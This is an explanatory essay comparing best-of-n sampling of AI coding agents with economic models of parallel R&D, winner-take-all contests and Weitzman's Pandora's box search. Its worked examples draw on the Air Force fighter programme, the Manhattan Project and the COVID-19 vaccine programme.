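# Parallel R&amp;D paths and winner-take-all tournaments as precedents for best-of-n AI attempts

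## When only the best of several attempts counts

Best-of-n means running one task n times and keeping only the best result. For example, a programmer might have an AI model repair the same bug four times, compare the repairs, and apply only one. The sponsor is whoever pays for the attempts and gets to use the one that is kept. The selector is whatever determines which attempt is best, such as the programmer's judgment, a set of automatic tests, or a second model that scores the attempts.

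Economists have studied two older arrangements in which only the best of several attempts counts. A government agency that needs a new technology can pay several teams to develop it along different lines and then use one design. A contest organiser can give the whole prize to the top entrant. A long shot, meaning an attempt with a small chance of a very good result and a large chance of a worthless one, is usually a poor bet by itself, but it may be worth including in a group where only the best result matters. But entrants who care only about finishing first may take more risk than the person paying for the contest would like.

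Makers of coding tools now offer best-of-n as a setting. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference for its coding agent Codex, lists an `--attempts` option that accepts a number from one to four and defaults to one. Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, has a `/best-of-n` command that sends one task to several models at once. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, each run works in its own copy of the project, the user picks a winner, and the editor does not merge anything into the main copy automatically. Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog* gives a limit of eight parallel agents per prompt. In version 2.2, Cursor added an automatic selector that waits for all the agents to finish, evaluates every solution, and recommends one with a comment explaining why. A reply in the forum thread *What's the new Cycle Agent Count option?* warns that each model consumes tokens, the units of text that providers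 commonly charge for.

### What the sponsor receives

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the values of the n results and c for the price of one attempt. The sponsor's payoff is

max(x₁, …, xₙ) − nc.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) uses the same objective for language models: the best reward observed minus the total cost of the attempts.

A bad attempt costs the sponsor no more than its price, because only the best result counts. An attempt's marginal contribution is the best result with the attempt included minus the best result without it. Before subtracting the attempt's price, this is never negative. If the best of the other attempts is worth 60, a new attempt worth 0 or 59 contributes nothing, and one worth 100 contributes 40.

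That floor depends on two conditions. First, the sponsor must be able to discard a failure without further harm. Giving each agent its own copy of a project's files roughly meets this condition, because an agent that ruins its copy leaves the real project intact. Separate copies don't help if an agent deletes records from a live database, since selecting another attempt won't restore them. Second, the selector must recognise the best attempt, which we assume for now.

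Most payoffs in ordinary economic life add or average results, so a disaster counts in full. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) contrast manufacturers with organisations looking for a new product. Most manufacturers would rather make 100 good units than one exceptional unit and 99 for the scrap heap, while an organisation looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 that are merely good. Earlier brainstorming experiments had mostly scored groups by the number of their ideas or the average quality, and Girotra and colleagues object that neither measures what the organisation wants. In their model, the quality of the chosen idea depends on the number of ideas, their mean quality, their variance and the group's ability to tell good from bad. If the payoff were additive and the sponsor indifferent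 to risk, the variance would not matter.

AI researchers measure this quantity with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and max@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability w, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − w)^k. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses pass@k for results that are either right or wrong and max@k for results with graded scores. In coding, the selector is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Neither measure subtracts the cost of the attempts, so neither can fall as k grows. A sponsor deciding how many attempts to buy has to subtract that cost separately.

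### A safe approach and a long shot

Suppose that a task allows two approaches and that every attempt costs 2.

| Approach | Result | Average result | Average after cost, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 for certain | 60 | 58 |
| Long shot | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 8 |

For a single attempt, the safe approach is far better. The long shot would need a success probability of 0.6, six times what it has, to match the safe approach on average. If the sponsor's payoff were the sum of the results, the safe approach would be better for any number of attempts, because each attempt would add its own average regardless of the others. When only the best result counts, the value of an attempt depends on how the others turn out, so the approach that is better for a single attempt may not be better for a group.

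Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, give an example in which the ranking of two methods reverses when the user keeps the better of two answers. The first method scores 6 on average and the second scores 5, so a user who takes one answer prefers the first. When the user keeps the better of two answers, the expected scores are 6 and 7.5. These numbers would result if the first method always scored 6 and the second scored 10 or 0 with equal chance. Two answers from the second method would both score 0 a quarter of the time, and the better one would score 10 the rest of the time.

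### Spread, correlation and policy

The erratic method's results are more dispersed than the steady one's, and their average is lower. To isolate the effect of dispersion, economists use the mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed but keeps their average the same, such as replacing a sure 60 with an even chance of 40 or 80. When attempts are independent, such a change raises the expected maximum or leaves it the same. The long shot in the table is not a mean-preserving spread of the safe approach, because its average is 50 points lower. Whether its greater dispersion makes up for that depends on the numbers.

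Correlation, the degree to which the results of two attempts move together, matters as much as spread. The erratic method has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, so two independent attempts have an expected best score of 7.5. If the two always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing and the expected best score is 5. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, it is 10. Each attempt has the same odds in all three cases, so the differences come only from correlation.

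AI attempts are correlated partly because one model produces many of them. All copies of a model share a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. Their answers can still differ because each copy normally draws its response at random from those probabilities, much as two people can roll the same loaded die and get different numbers. A user quoted in the forum thread *Cursor 2.0.x* asked why anyone would run one prompt several times on one model when the results would presumably be so similar. The reply was that a model's approaches can differ a good deal on challenging tasks.

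Both may be right, depending on the task. Suppose one model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while a second has an even chance on every task. Both succeed 50% of the time with one attempt, so a single-attempt success rate cannot distinguish them. The first model still succeeds 50% of the time with ten attempts, while the second succeeds 75% of the time with two. So a sponsor who does not know in advance whether a task is within the model's reach faces correlated attempts, even when the draws are independent given the prompt.

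### Sponsors, rivals and copies

Who chooses the attempts, and for what reward, changes the problem even when the results and the prices stay fixed.

When a sponsor chooses all the attempts, it can give one team a safe approach and another a risky one, and it gains from the best result whichever team produces it. Research on parallel development takes the sponsor's point of view. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* examines a project manager's decision to continue with two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. In these models, the teams have no stake of their own in being picked.

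In a winner-take-all contest, each entrant chooses its own attempt and receives a fixed prize only if it finishes first, minus what it spent whether or not it wins. The margin of victory doesn't matter to the entrant, though it matters a great deal to the sponsor. Contest theorists therefore study how entrants would change the distribution of their own results to win. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* models entrants who can change how much their performance varies and how closely it tracks the others' performance. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), entrants choose their effort and the distribution of their luck together.

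Copies of one model fit neither description well. They may all serve the same goal, as the sponsor's teams do, but no one has given them different roles. If they share a policy, receive the same prompt and cannot see one another, no copy can know that it should be the one to try the long shot. Game theorists have studied this problem under other names. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) represents a team with limited communication as one forgetful agent, and notes that a single agent running in several copies has the same structure, because one copy does not know what another just knew.

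Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, illustrate the difficulty with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both choose the same group. A dispatcher could assign the trips and get 2 every time. Without one, two taxis running the same program can do no better than each tossing a fair coin, which sends them to different groups half the time and earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because any choice earns 1.5 on average as long as the other tosses a coin. The loss is also hard to avoid by building a better model. *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows that two agents who draw from one shared distribution over eight options pick different ones with probability at most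 7/8, whatever the model, the prompt or the randomness setting.

Without randomness, copies do worse still. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that a shared deterministic policy gives identical outputs for agents with identical observations, so in best-of-n all n attempts would give the same result. But randomising is not always better. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all take a plain action, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes a special role and the other nine support it. Any other combination earns nothing. Exactly one robot is most likely to take the special role when each does so with probability 0.1, but even then it happens only about 39% of the time, so the robots should all take the plain action.

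A user can restore some of the sponsor's control by giving the copies different instructions or by using different models. In Cursor's multi-model runs, the models are isolated from one another, but the user chooses which ones take part. A reply in the forum thread *Can someone explain what this Use Multiple Models toggle actually does* describes the feature as competition rather than collaboration. That is a fair description of the selection, but it does not make the models rivals in the economists' sense, which requires a reward for winning.

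Whether an AI attempt resembles a sponsor's project or a contestant's entry therefore depends largely on how developers trained the model. Zhang and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, maximises the average score of a single response. In the example above, such training favours the safe approach at 60 over the long shot at 10, however many attempts users later make. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) objects that optimising for a single response does not match how people use language models, since they often prompt several times and look for one good answer.

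Training on the best attempt in a group aligns the model's objective with the sponsor's, at least before costs, but the right attempts must get the credit. If every attempt receives the group's top score, training also reinforces poor answers that happened to share a group with a good one, a fault that Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. They instead weight each response by its marginal contribution. For right-or-wrong tasks with k attempts, each with probability w of success, the weight on a correct answer is k(1 − w)^(k−1), where (1 − w)^(k−1) is the chance that all the other attempts fail. With ten attempts and an even chance of success on each, the other nine all fail on average in one group out of 512, so one more correct answer is worth very little.

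A developer could instead reward an attempt for being selected, which would reproduce the contestant's incentive. Suppose the best of the other attempts scores 60. An attempt that scores 61 would then earn the same reward as one that scores 100, although their marginal contributions are 1 and 40.

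## Running several development paths at once

Economists took up parallel development because of a dispute about how the US Air Force should buy weapons. In the 1950s the Air Force funded most of the work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's main method was systems analysis, in which analysts specified many possible versions of a weapon system, estimated what each would cost and achieve, and recommended the best. Their first large study covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. In *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, Hounshell (1997) calls the study a debacle because the analysts had assumed a single strike and ignored how little fissile material the country had. Some in the Air Force wanted to plan even more tightly, by ordering production tools while engineers were still designing the weapon.

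Several RAND economists doubted that anyone could plan unproven technology so exactly. Armen Alchian had warned as early as 1953 against using systems analysis for programmes that depended heavily on research, according to a history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Armen Alchian’s radical proposal for military R&D* (2020). A small group under Burton Klein then reviewed the development record. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) covered many of the postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing and navigation systems. The same year, Klein wrote in *Fortune* that military research needed more competition and duplication.

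The record described in Klein's (1962) *The Decision Making Problem in Development* supported the doubts. Of six fighter projects, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, three had different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Among 24 weapon programmes begun since the war, only three kept the engine their designers first chose. Klein contrasts this with building a bridge, where engineers choose among alternatives they already understand. A weapons developer has to find out what the alternatives are, and can often do so fairly cheaply before committing to one.

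Nelson turned this advice into a model. In his 1959 memorandum, the case for parallel work is clearest when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. He adds that if time is short, the sponsor should run more projects at once and spend faster on each.

### Nelson's fighter

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and cannot tell which of several proposed designs is good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months. Each design has a 0.4 probability of proving good in the tests, in which case it needs another $50m and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is poor and needs another $100m and 50 months. Both kinds end in a usable fighter, so only cost and time vary. The Air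 Force tests n prototypes at once and finishes one, choosing a good one if it has any.

All n designs turn out poor with probability 0.6ⁿ. The averages are therefore:

expected cost in $ millions = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

With one prototype, the project costs an average of $90m and takes 58 months. Two prototypes reduce this to $88m and 50.8 months. The second costs $10m but lowers the average cost of finishing by $12m, because it makes a good design more likely. A third also costs $10m but saves only another $7.2m, so the average cost rises to $90.8m while the time falls to 46.5 months. From the third prototype on, the Air Force has to pay more to finish sooner. If each month of delay costs it $1m, the totals for one, two, three and four prototypes are $148m, $138.8m, $137.3m and $140.4m, so three prototypes cost the least.

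The same arithmetic explains Nelson's conditions. If each design is good with probability p, the second prototype saves an average of $50m × p(1 − p). The saving is $12m at p = 0.4 and peaks at $12.5m at p = 0.5, but it is only $4.5m at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, less than half the prototype's price. So the second prototype pays for itself only when the sponsor is very unsure how a design will turn out. Even at p = 0.4, it would not pay for itself if it cost more than $12m. The saving is also proportional to the $50m gap between the costs of finishing a good design and a poor one, which is likely to be wider in an ambitious programme.

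Nelson's figures also assume that the designs succeed or fail independently. If the two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the second prototype saves only 12(1 − ρ), so it costs more than it saves once ρ exceeds one-sixth. The correlation may well be higher than that for two teams that rely on the same untested engine, or for two copies of one AI model.

### Trying prototypes one after another

Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel paths only with a single path. The Air Force could instead test one prototype, finish it if it is good, and start another only if it is poor. Suppose it tries up to three in this way and finishes the third whatever the tests show. The chance of ending with a good design is 78.4%, the same as with three in parallel. The Air Force builds the second prototype with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.36, so it builds 1.96 prototypes on average instead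 of three. This lowers the average cost to $80.4m, but the average time rises to 65.7 months.

The better plan now depends on how much each month of delay costs. Costs in this table are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns add the cost of delay at different monthly rates.

| Plan | Cost | Months | Total at $0.4m a month | Total at $0.6m a month | Total at $1m a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
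| Up to three in series | 80.4 | 65.7 | 106.7 | 119.8 | 146.1 |
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 113.2 | 124.8 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 108.3 | 118.5 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 109.4 | 118.7 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 114.0 | 122.8 | 140.4 |

Running two prototypes in parallel costs $7.6m more than the series and saves 14.9 months, so it is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $0.51m. Adding a third costs another $2.8m and saves 4.3 more months, which is worthwhile above about $0.65m a month. Two parallel paths are therefore best only when a month is worth between about $0.51m and $0.65m. Three are best from there up to about $2.2m, when a fourth becomes worthwhile.

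A sponsor can also combine the two approaches. Nelson's rule commits the Air Force to finishing a poor design whenever every design in the first batch is poor. On his own figures, that is a mistake if new designs with the same odds are available. Finishing a poor design takes another $100m and 50 months, while testing three new designs and finishing the best takes $90.8m and 46.5 months on average. If the Air Force tests two designs at once, and two more only if both are poor, the project costs $83.7m and takes 51.1 months on average. This plan beats every plan in the table when a month's delay costs between roughly $0.22m and $1.55m.

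Scherer also objects to putting a flat price on each month. A finished project yields benefits over many years, and a delay forfeits those that would have come first. He would choose the completion date T that maximises

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T),

where v(t) is the rate of benefit at time t, r is the discount rate, C(T) is the cost of finishing by T, and the integral runs from T to the end of the planning period. The more valuable the finished product, the more it is worth paying for speed.

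To see how far series scheduling helps, Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a much harder search. Each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and succeeds with probability 0.01, which he compares to the odds in early animal screening of drug molecules. One success is enough, and it brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, discounted at 6%. If all the trials must run in one year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 0.662 chance of at least one success. If the sponsor can spread the trials over four years and stop after any year with a success, the most profitable plan allows up to 264 trials and raises that chance to 0.930.

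The larger plan schedules 66 trials a year, for a total of 264, but an early success often makes the later ones unnecessary, so the sponsor pays for about 127 on average. That is 19 more than under the one-year plan, and the chance of failure falls from about a third to 7%. The sponsor also waits longer, 1.92 years on average instead of one. Two periods were substantially more profitable than one, while a third and fourth added little. Holding some trials back increases profit even though this calculation assumes that the sponsor learns nothing about the other trials from a failed one.

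The batches can differ in size. In 1966 Scherer gave an example in which each project had a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wanted a 95% chance of at least one success. He found that the cheapest schedule over six periods was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. The large batches come last because the sponsor will probably never pay for them. If the approaches have different chances of success, the sponsor should try the most likely first. Pandora's rule is a more general way to choose the order, and also allows for different prices and payoffs.

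### When a few successes are worth far more than the rest

In these calculations every success has the same payoff, but real payoffs vary widely. Scherer cites samples in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. To study uneven payoffs, he imagined research as throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff.

Scherer drew the payoffs from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. A typical cell was worth about $1,000, while the best cell on a board was worth $334,532 on average over 40 boards. Someone with perfect aim would hit every cell worth more than the price of a throw, which meant 22 cells at $6,000 a throw and 15 at $12,000. Scherer's sponsor aimed at random and paid for between 5 and 100 throws. At $4,000 a throw or less, profits were highest at 100 throws, the most he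 tried, even though about 36 of them hit cells that had already been hit and added nothing. The most profitable number was 50 at $6,000 a throw and 20 at $8,000.

The results at the higher prices owe much to luck. The average cell was worth $7,032, so a random throw costing $8,000 should lose money on average, however many the sponsor buys. Scherer's 20 throws at that price nevertheless made an average profit of $80,650. Forty boards are too few to average out payoffs this uneven, and Scherer acknowledges that the 20-throw trials were particularly lucky. He says only that the best number of throws is between 15 and 40 when the average throw roughly breaks even.

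The experiment also scores throws differently from best-of-n. Scherer's sponsor collects the payoff of every new cell it hits, as a drug company might sell several products at once, whereas best-of-n counts only the highest hit. An extra throw never adds more to the maximum than to the sum, so a sponsor who could keep only one result would buy the same number of throws or fewer. The single best cell held almost half the value of an average board, which narrows the difference between the two rules. Even a sponsor who collects every payoff therefore depends heavily on one unlikely hit.

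### The atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case of parallel development. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is rare and very hard to separate from the common form of uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor. Scherer counts five approaches that the government supported at first. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) lists four that were under consideration in May 1942: separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, by centrifuge or by electromagnets, and making plutonium. Thermal diffusion had already been set aside.

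Expert opinion about these methods kept changing. In 1940 many scientists thought the centrifuge was the best hope. In July 1941 a British committee rejected every method except gaseous diffusion. By March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the electromagnetic method might be a short cut. In May the project's leaders found no clear front-runner and recommended pushing ahead with all four. In November they cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and ranked gaseous diffusion below the main plutonium and electromagnetic plants. Within weeks a review committee had moved gaseous diffusion to first place. By late summer 1943 it had slipped again, and its plant was now meant to supply partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, revived thermal diffusion,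 which government advisers had judged in 1940 to be not worth pursuing.

If the leaders had backed only the favourite of 1940, they would have spent the money on the centrifuge. The project clearly had the uncertainty in Nelson's model, but it lacked the cheap prototypes. Scherer reports that in May 1942 each approach was expected to cost about $100m. The leaders later skipped most pilot plants and went straight to full-scale construction. They accepted the expense because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In October 1942 Groves told the Chicago scientists designing the plutonium reactor that time was worth more than money, and that they should pursue several designs if none stood out. In terms of Nelson's example, the sponsor put a very high price on each month of delay.

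The project also used the results of more than one path. As the separation methods ran into trouble, Groves planned to combine them by feeding one plant's slightly enriched uranium into another, so a method too weak to make bomb material by itself could still contribute. The two bomb designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium, both went into use. Valuing each path only by how much it improved the best single result would have understated the value of such paths, because the sponsor could combine their results.

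Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020, similarly backed six main candidates built on three different technologies, and paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Using several technologies made it less likely that one flaw would cause every candidate to fail. The government could also use more than one successful vaccine, since no single manufacturer could supply enough doses quickly.

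### What the sponsor learned midway

In these programmes the sponsor could compare the paths before they were finished. The Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee reported on how each method had progressed since June 1942. Groves and his advisers could then cancel one method, expand another and change the purpose of a third. Stopping a path was sometimes hard. In October 1942 the chemist James Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in the race, but the Nuclear Museum describes the effort to end work on it as long and bitter.

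Klein and Scherer disagreed about how much a sponsor can learn early. Klein reports that testing a preliminary jet engine, for perhaps $5m to $15m, gave a much better forecast of its performance than a design study could, in a field where serious problems might still appear after $150m of spending. Once a third to a half of the development money was spent, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. Scherer, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, agreed that doubts about technical feasibility fall sharply early on, but thought that doubts about reliability, running costs and military usefulness often last until late in a project. He also warned that parallel paths spread the best engineers thinly and can produce alternatives faster than managers can choose among them. Klein replied that he wanted much more evidence before accepting that development was so predictable. Both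 views imply that a cheap early test helps only if it measures the quality that will decide the choice.

Isolated AI attempts usually have no such midpoint. If a user starts several attempts and looks at them only when all have finished, the user pays full price for each one. In Nelson's fighter example, if the Air Force had to carry both designs to completion instead of choosing between them after the prototype tests, two paths would still deliver a fighter in 50.8 months on average, but they would cost $180m instead of $88m. Compared with a single path, the sponsor would pay an extra $90m to save 7.2 months, which makes sense only if each month is worth at least $12.5m.

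The loss is especially serious for long shots. A sponsor who can drop a failing design after the prototype risks $10m on it, while one who must finish every path risks nine times as much on average. Isolated copies cannot make up for this, because a copy trying something risky gets no signal when another's success has made its work unnecessary. A user can recover some of the advantage that Nelson's sponsor had by reading the plans or partial results, stopping the weaker attempts and starting new ones.

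## Which option to try first when search can stop early

A sponsor who runs attempts one at a time can stop as soon as a result is good enough. Nelson's prototypes all had the same odds and the same price, so the Air Force could build them in any order. When the options differ, the sponsor has to choose an order as well as a stopping point. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives a simple rule for both.

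Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward x and costs c to open. She knows each box's cost and the odds of every reward it might hold, and the rewards are independent. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and sees each reward before deciding whether to continue. When she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found, so her payoff is the same as the sponsor's in best-of-n, except that she can stop early.

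### The reservation price

Suppose Pandora already holds a sure reward of z and only one closed box is left. If the box holds more than z, she gains the difference. If it holds less, she keeps z and has lost only the price of opening. Opening the box is worthwhile if the average gain, E[max(x − z, 0)], is greater than c. The better her sure reward, the less she can expect to gain. The box's reservation price is the value of z at which she is indifferent:

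c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

Pandora's rule is to open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so she can rank a long list of options without working through every possible plan.

If a box holds R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), which gives

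z = R − c/p.

The reservation price, R − c/p, is what Pandora would earn on average if she had an endless supply of identical boxes. She would open an average of 1/p boxes to find one success, pay c for each, and collect R once. In the earlier example, the reservation price is 100 − 2/0.1 = 80 for the long shot and 60 − 2 = 58 for the safe approach. The sponsor should therefore try the long shot first, even though it is a much worse choice when only one attempt is allowed.

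Suppose the sponsor has seven independent long shots and one safe approach. It tries the long shots in turn, stops at the first success, and uses the safe approach only if all seven fail. At least one long shot succeeds with probability 0.522. The sponsor pays for 5.2 long shots on average, which costs 10.4, and falls back on the safe approach with probability 0.478. Its average payoff is

52.2 − 10.4 + 0.478 × 58 ≈ 69.5,

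compared with 58 from the safe approach alone.

Most of that gain comes from having the long shots available and being able to stop, and little from the order. A sponsor who began with the safe approach would still go on to the long shots, because the 60 in hand is less than 80. That sponsor would earn 68.4. Starting with the long shots adds only about 1, which is the price of the safe attempt multiplied by the 52% chance of not needing it.

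### Alpha and omega

Weitzman introduced the rule with the example of an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop either of two technologies, and would use only one even if both worked. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, with equal chance | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
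| Average value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The best plan is to start with omega and try alpha only if omega fails. Its average value is 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with alpha, which is cheaper and quicker and has savings that are higher on average and vary less.

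The reservation prices in the table allow for delay. If β is the present value of receiving 1 when the box's contents become known, the equation is

c = βE[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z.

The last term is the value lost by collecting z later. Alpha has β = 1/1.1 and omega has β = 1/1.21, so delay counts more against omega.

The reason for starting with omega is easier to see without discounting. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) work through this version in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. The reservation prices are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. If the organisation starts with alpha, it will always develop omega too, because even alpha's best result, savings of 100, is below omega's reservation price. It therefore pays for both and earns 75 on average. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha whenever omega succeeds. That saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five and raises the average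 to 78.

### Why bad outcomes do not affect the order

Only rewards above the reservation price z enter the equation, so moving probability among values below z does not change z. Weitzman explains that Pandora can always open a box later, so the only reason to open it now is the chance that it will end the search. A poor reward does not end the search, so how poor it is does not affect the order.

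An option's lower outcome can still make a large difference to the payoff. In the undiscounted example, if alpha's lower outcome falls from 55 to 0, alpha's reservation price is still 70 and omega still comes first, but the average payoff falls from 78 to 56.

Greater dispersion above z, however, raises the reservation price. A mean-preserving spread can therefore move a box forward in the order but never back. Weitzman concludes that, among options that are otherwise alike, those with a low probability and a high payoff "should be prime candidates for early investigation". Among boxes with the same average net gain, Pandora should start with the one least likely to succeed, because its prize must be larger. If the prizes and costs are the same, she should start with the one most likely to succeed, as Scherer advised. The long shot in the running example is worth trying because its prize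 is 100. If it paid less than 78, its reservation price would be below 58, and the sponsor would take the safe 60 and never try the long shot.

### Accidents that end the search

The argument about bad outcomes depends on being able to discard failures. In a footnote, Weitzman suggests a use of the model in which that is not always possible. There, 1 − β can represent the probability that investigating an option causes a catastrophic accident, which wipes out all rewards and ends the search. The equation for delay then applies unchanged.

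Give each long shot a 5% chance of such an accident, and leave the safe approach free of it. With β = 0.95, the long shot's reservation price solves

2 = 0.95 × 0.1 × (100 − z) − 0.05z,

so z is about 51.7 instead of 80. The safe approach, at 58, now comes first. Once the sponsor has its 60, it should not try the long shot at all. An accident risk of just over 3.5% is enough to reverse the order.

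This small risk matters because the sponsor takes it on every attempt, and a long shot usually needs many attempts. If the sponsor kept going until it had a success or an accident, about a third of its searches would end in an accident. The risk also matters more as the search goes well, because the sponsor has more to lose.

Some accidents, such as the deletion of live records, cause a loss even if the sponsor has found nothing yet. Weitzman notes that an uncertain cost can be replaced by its average if it is independent of everything else, so the sponsor can add the expected damage to the cost of the attempt. Because that cost is divided by p = 0.1, the reservation price falls by ten times the expected damage. A 1% chance of damage worth 220 adds 2.2 to the cost of each long shot and lowers its reservation price from 80 to 58, the same as the safe approach.

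### A shorter proof

Weitzman proved his rule by induction on the number of closed boxes. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, found a shorter argument for searches without delay. In their argument, an investor pays the cost c of opening a box and receives any part of its reward x above z if Pandora keeps it. By the definition of z, that excess is worth c on average, so the investor breaks even as long as Pandora never passes up a reward above z. Pandora can now open boxes for free, but a box is worth at most min(x, z) to her.

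To turn this into a proof, let I equal 1 if Pandora opens a certain box and 0 if she doesn't, and let A equal 1 if she keeps its reward. The box contributes Ax − Ic to her payoff. She decides whether to open it before she sees x, so she can replace c with max(x − z, 0) without changing the average. She can keep only a reward from an open box, so A is never greater than I. Therefore

E[Ax − Ic] = E[Ax − I max(x − z, 0)] ≤ E[A min(x, z)].

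Since Pandora keeps only one reward, no plan can earn more on average than the expected maximum of the capped values min(x, z). Her rule earns exactly that much because she stops and keeps any reward above its own box's z, so the reward she keeps always has the highest capped value.

The result also gives a quick way to calculate a search's average payoff. In the example with seven long shots, a success counts as 80 and the safe approach as 58, so the average payoff is 0.522 × 80 + 0.478 × 58 = 69.5, the same as before.

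### Where the rule fails

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize", and a limit on the number of boxes is enough to break it. If the organisation could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 alone against omega's 19.7. In the running example, a sponsor with a fixed number of attempts should use long shots for all but the last and keep the safe approach for the end. With n long shots before the safe approach, the average payoff is

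80 − 22 × 0.9ⁿ.

This comes to 58 with one attempt in total, 60.2 with two and 69.5 with eight. The right choice for a single AI attempt therefore depends on whether others can follow it. An agent should try the long shot if it knows it is the first of eight, and the safe option if it knows it is the last. If the agent can't tell its place in the sequence, the sponsor has to tell it or choose the approach for it.

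When boxes are correlated, opening one changes the odds for the others. Suppose the long shot works one time in five on half of all tasks and never works on the other half. Its overall chance of success is still 0.1, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is one where the long shot never works. After six failures, the next long shot has only about a 4% chance, and the sponsor should switch to the safe approach even if more long shots are available. If the attempts were independent, the sponsor would keep trying long shots. Weitzman thought it plausible that correlated boxes should come earlier in the order because they are more informative, but he saw little hope of a simple rule. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, later work showed that with arbitrary correlation, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn.

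The rule also requires Pandora to open boxes one at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues show how much a searcher can lose by opening them together when successes are very rare. Suppose each box holds 1,000 with probability 0.001 and costs 0.9 to open. A searcher with plenty of boxes who stops at the first success earns about 100 on average. One who must choose the number of boxes in advance does best with about 106, and earns only about 5 on average.

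Many AI systems fall between these extremes because they send several requests together and look at the answers before sending more. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) add a fixed cost for each batch and find that opening boxes in order of reservation price can fail badly. In their example, a batch costs 10 and can hold two boxes. One box pays 100 with probability 0.1, another pays 9 for certain, and each costs 1 to open. Neither is worth opening alone, but together they have an expected maximum of 18.1 and cost 12. A third box pays 100 for certain but costs 91 to open, which puts it between the other two in order of reservation price. A searcher who only groups neighbours in that order would therefore never form the one profitable batch.

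A version of Weitzman's rule still applies when the searcher can sample boxes repeatedly, as a user can with a language model. The searcher gives each possible batch a reservation price and repeats the best batch until a result exceeds that price. Dughmi and colleagues prove that finding the best batch is computationally hard in general.

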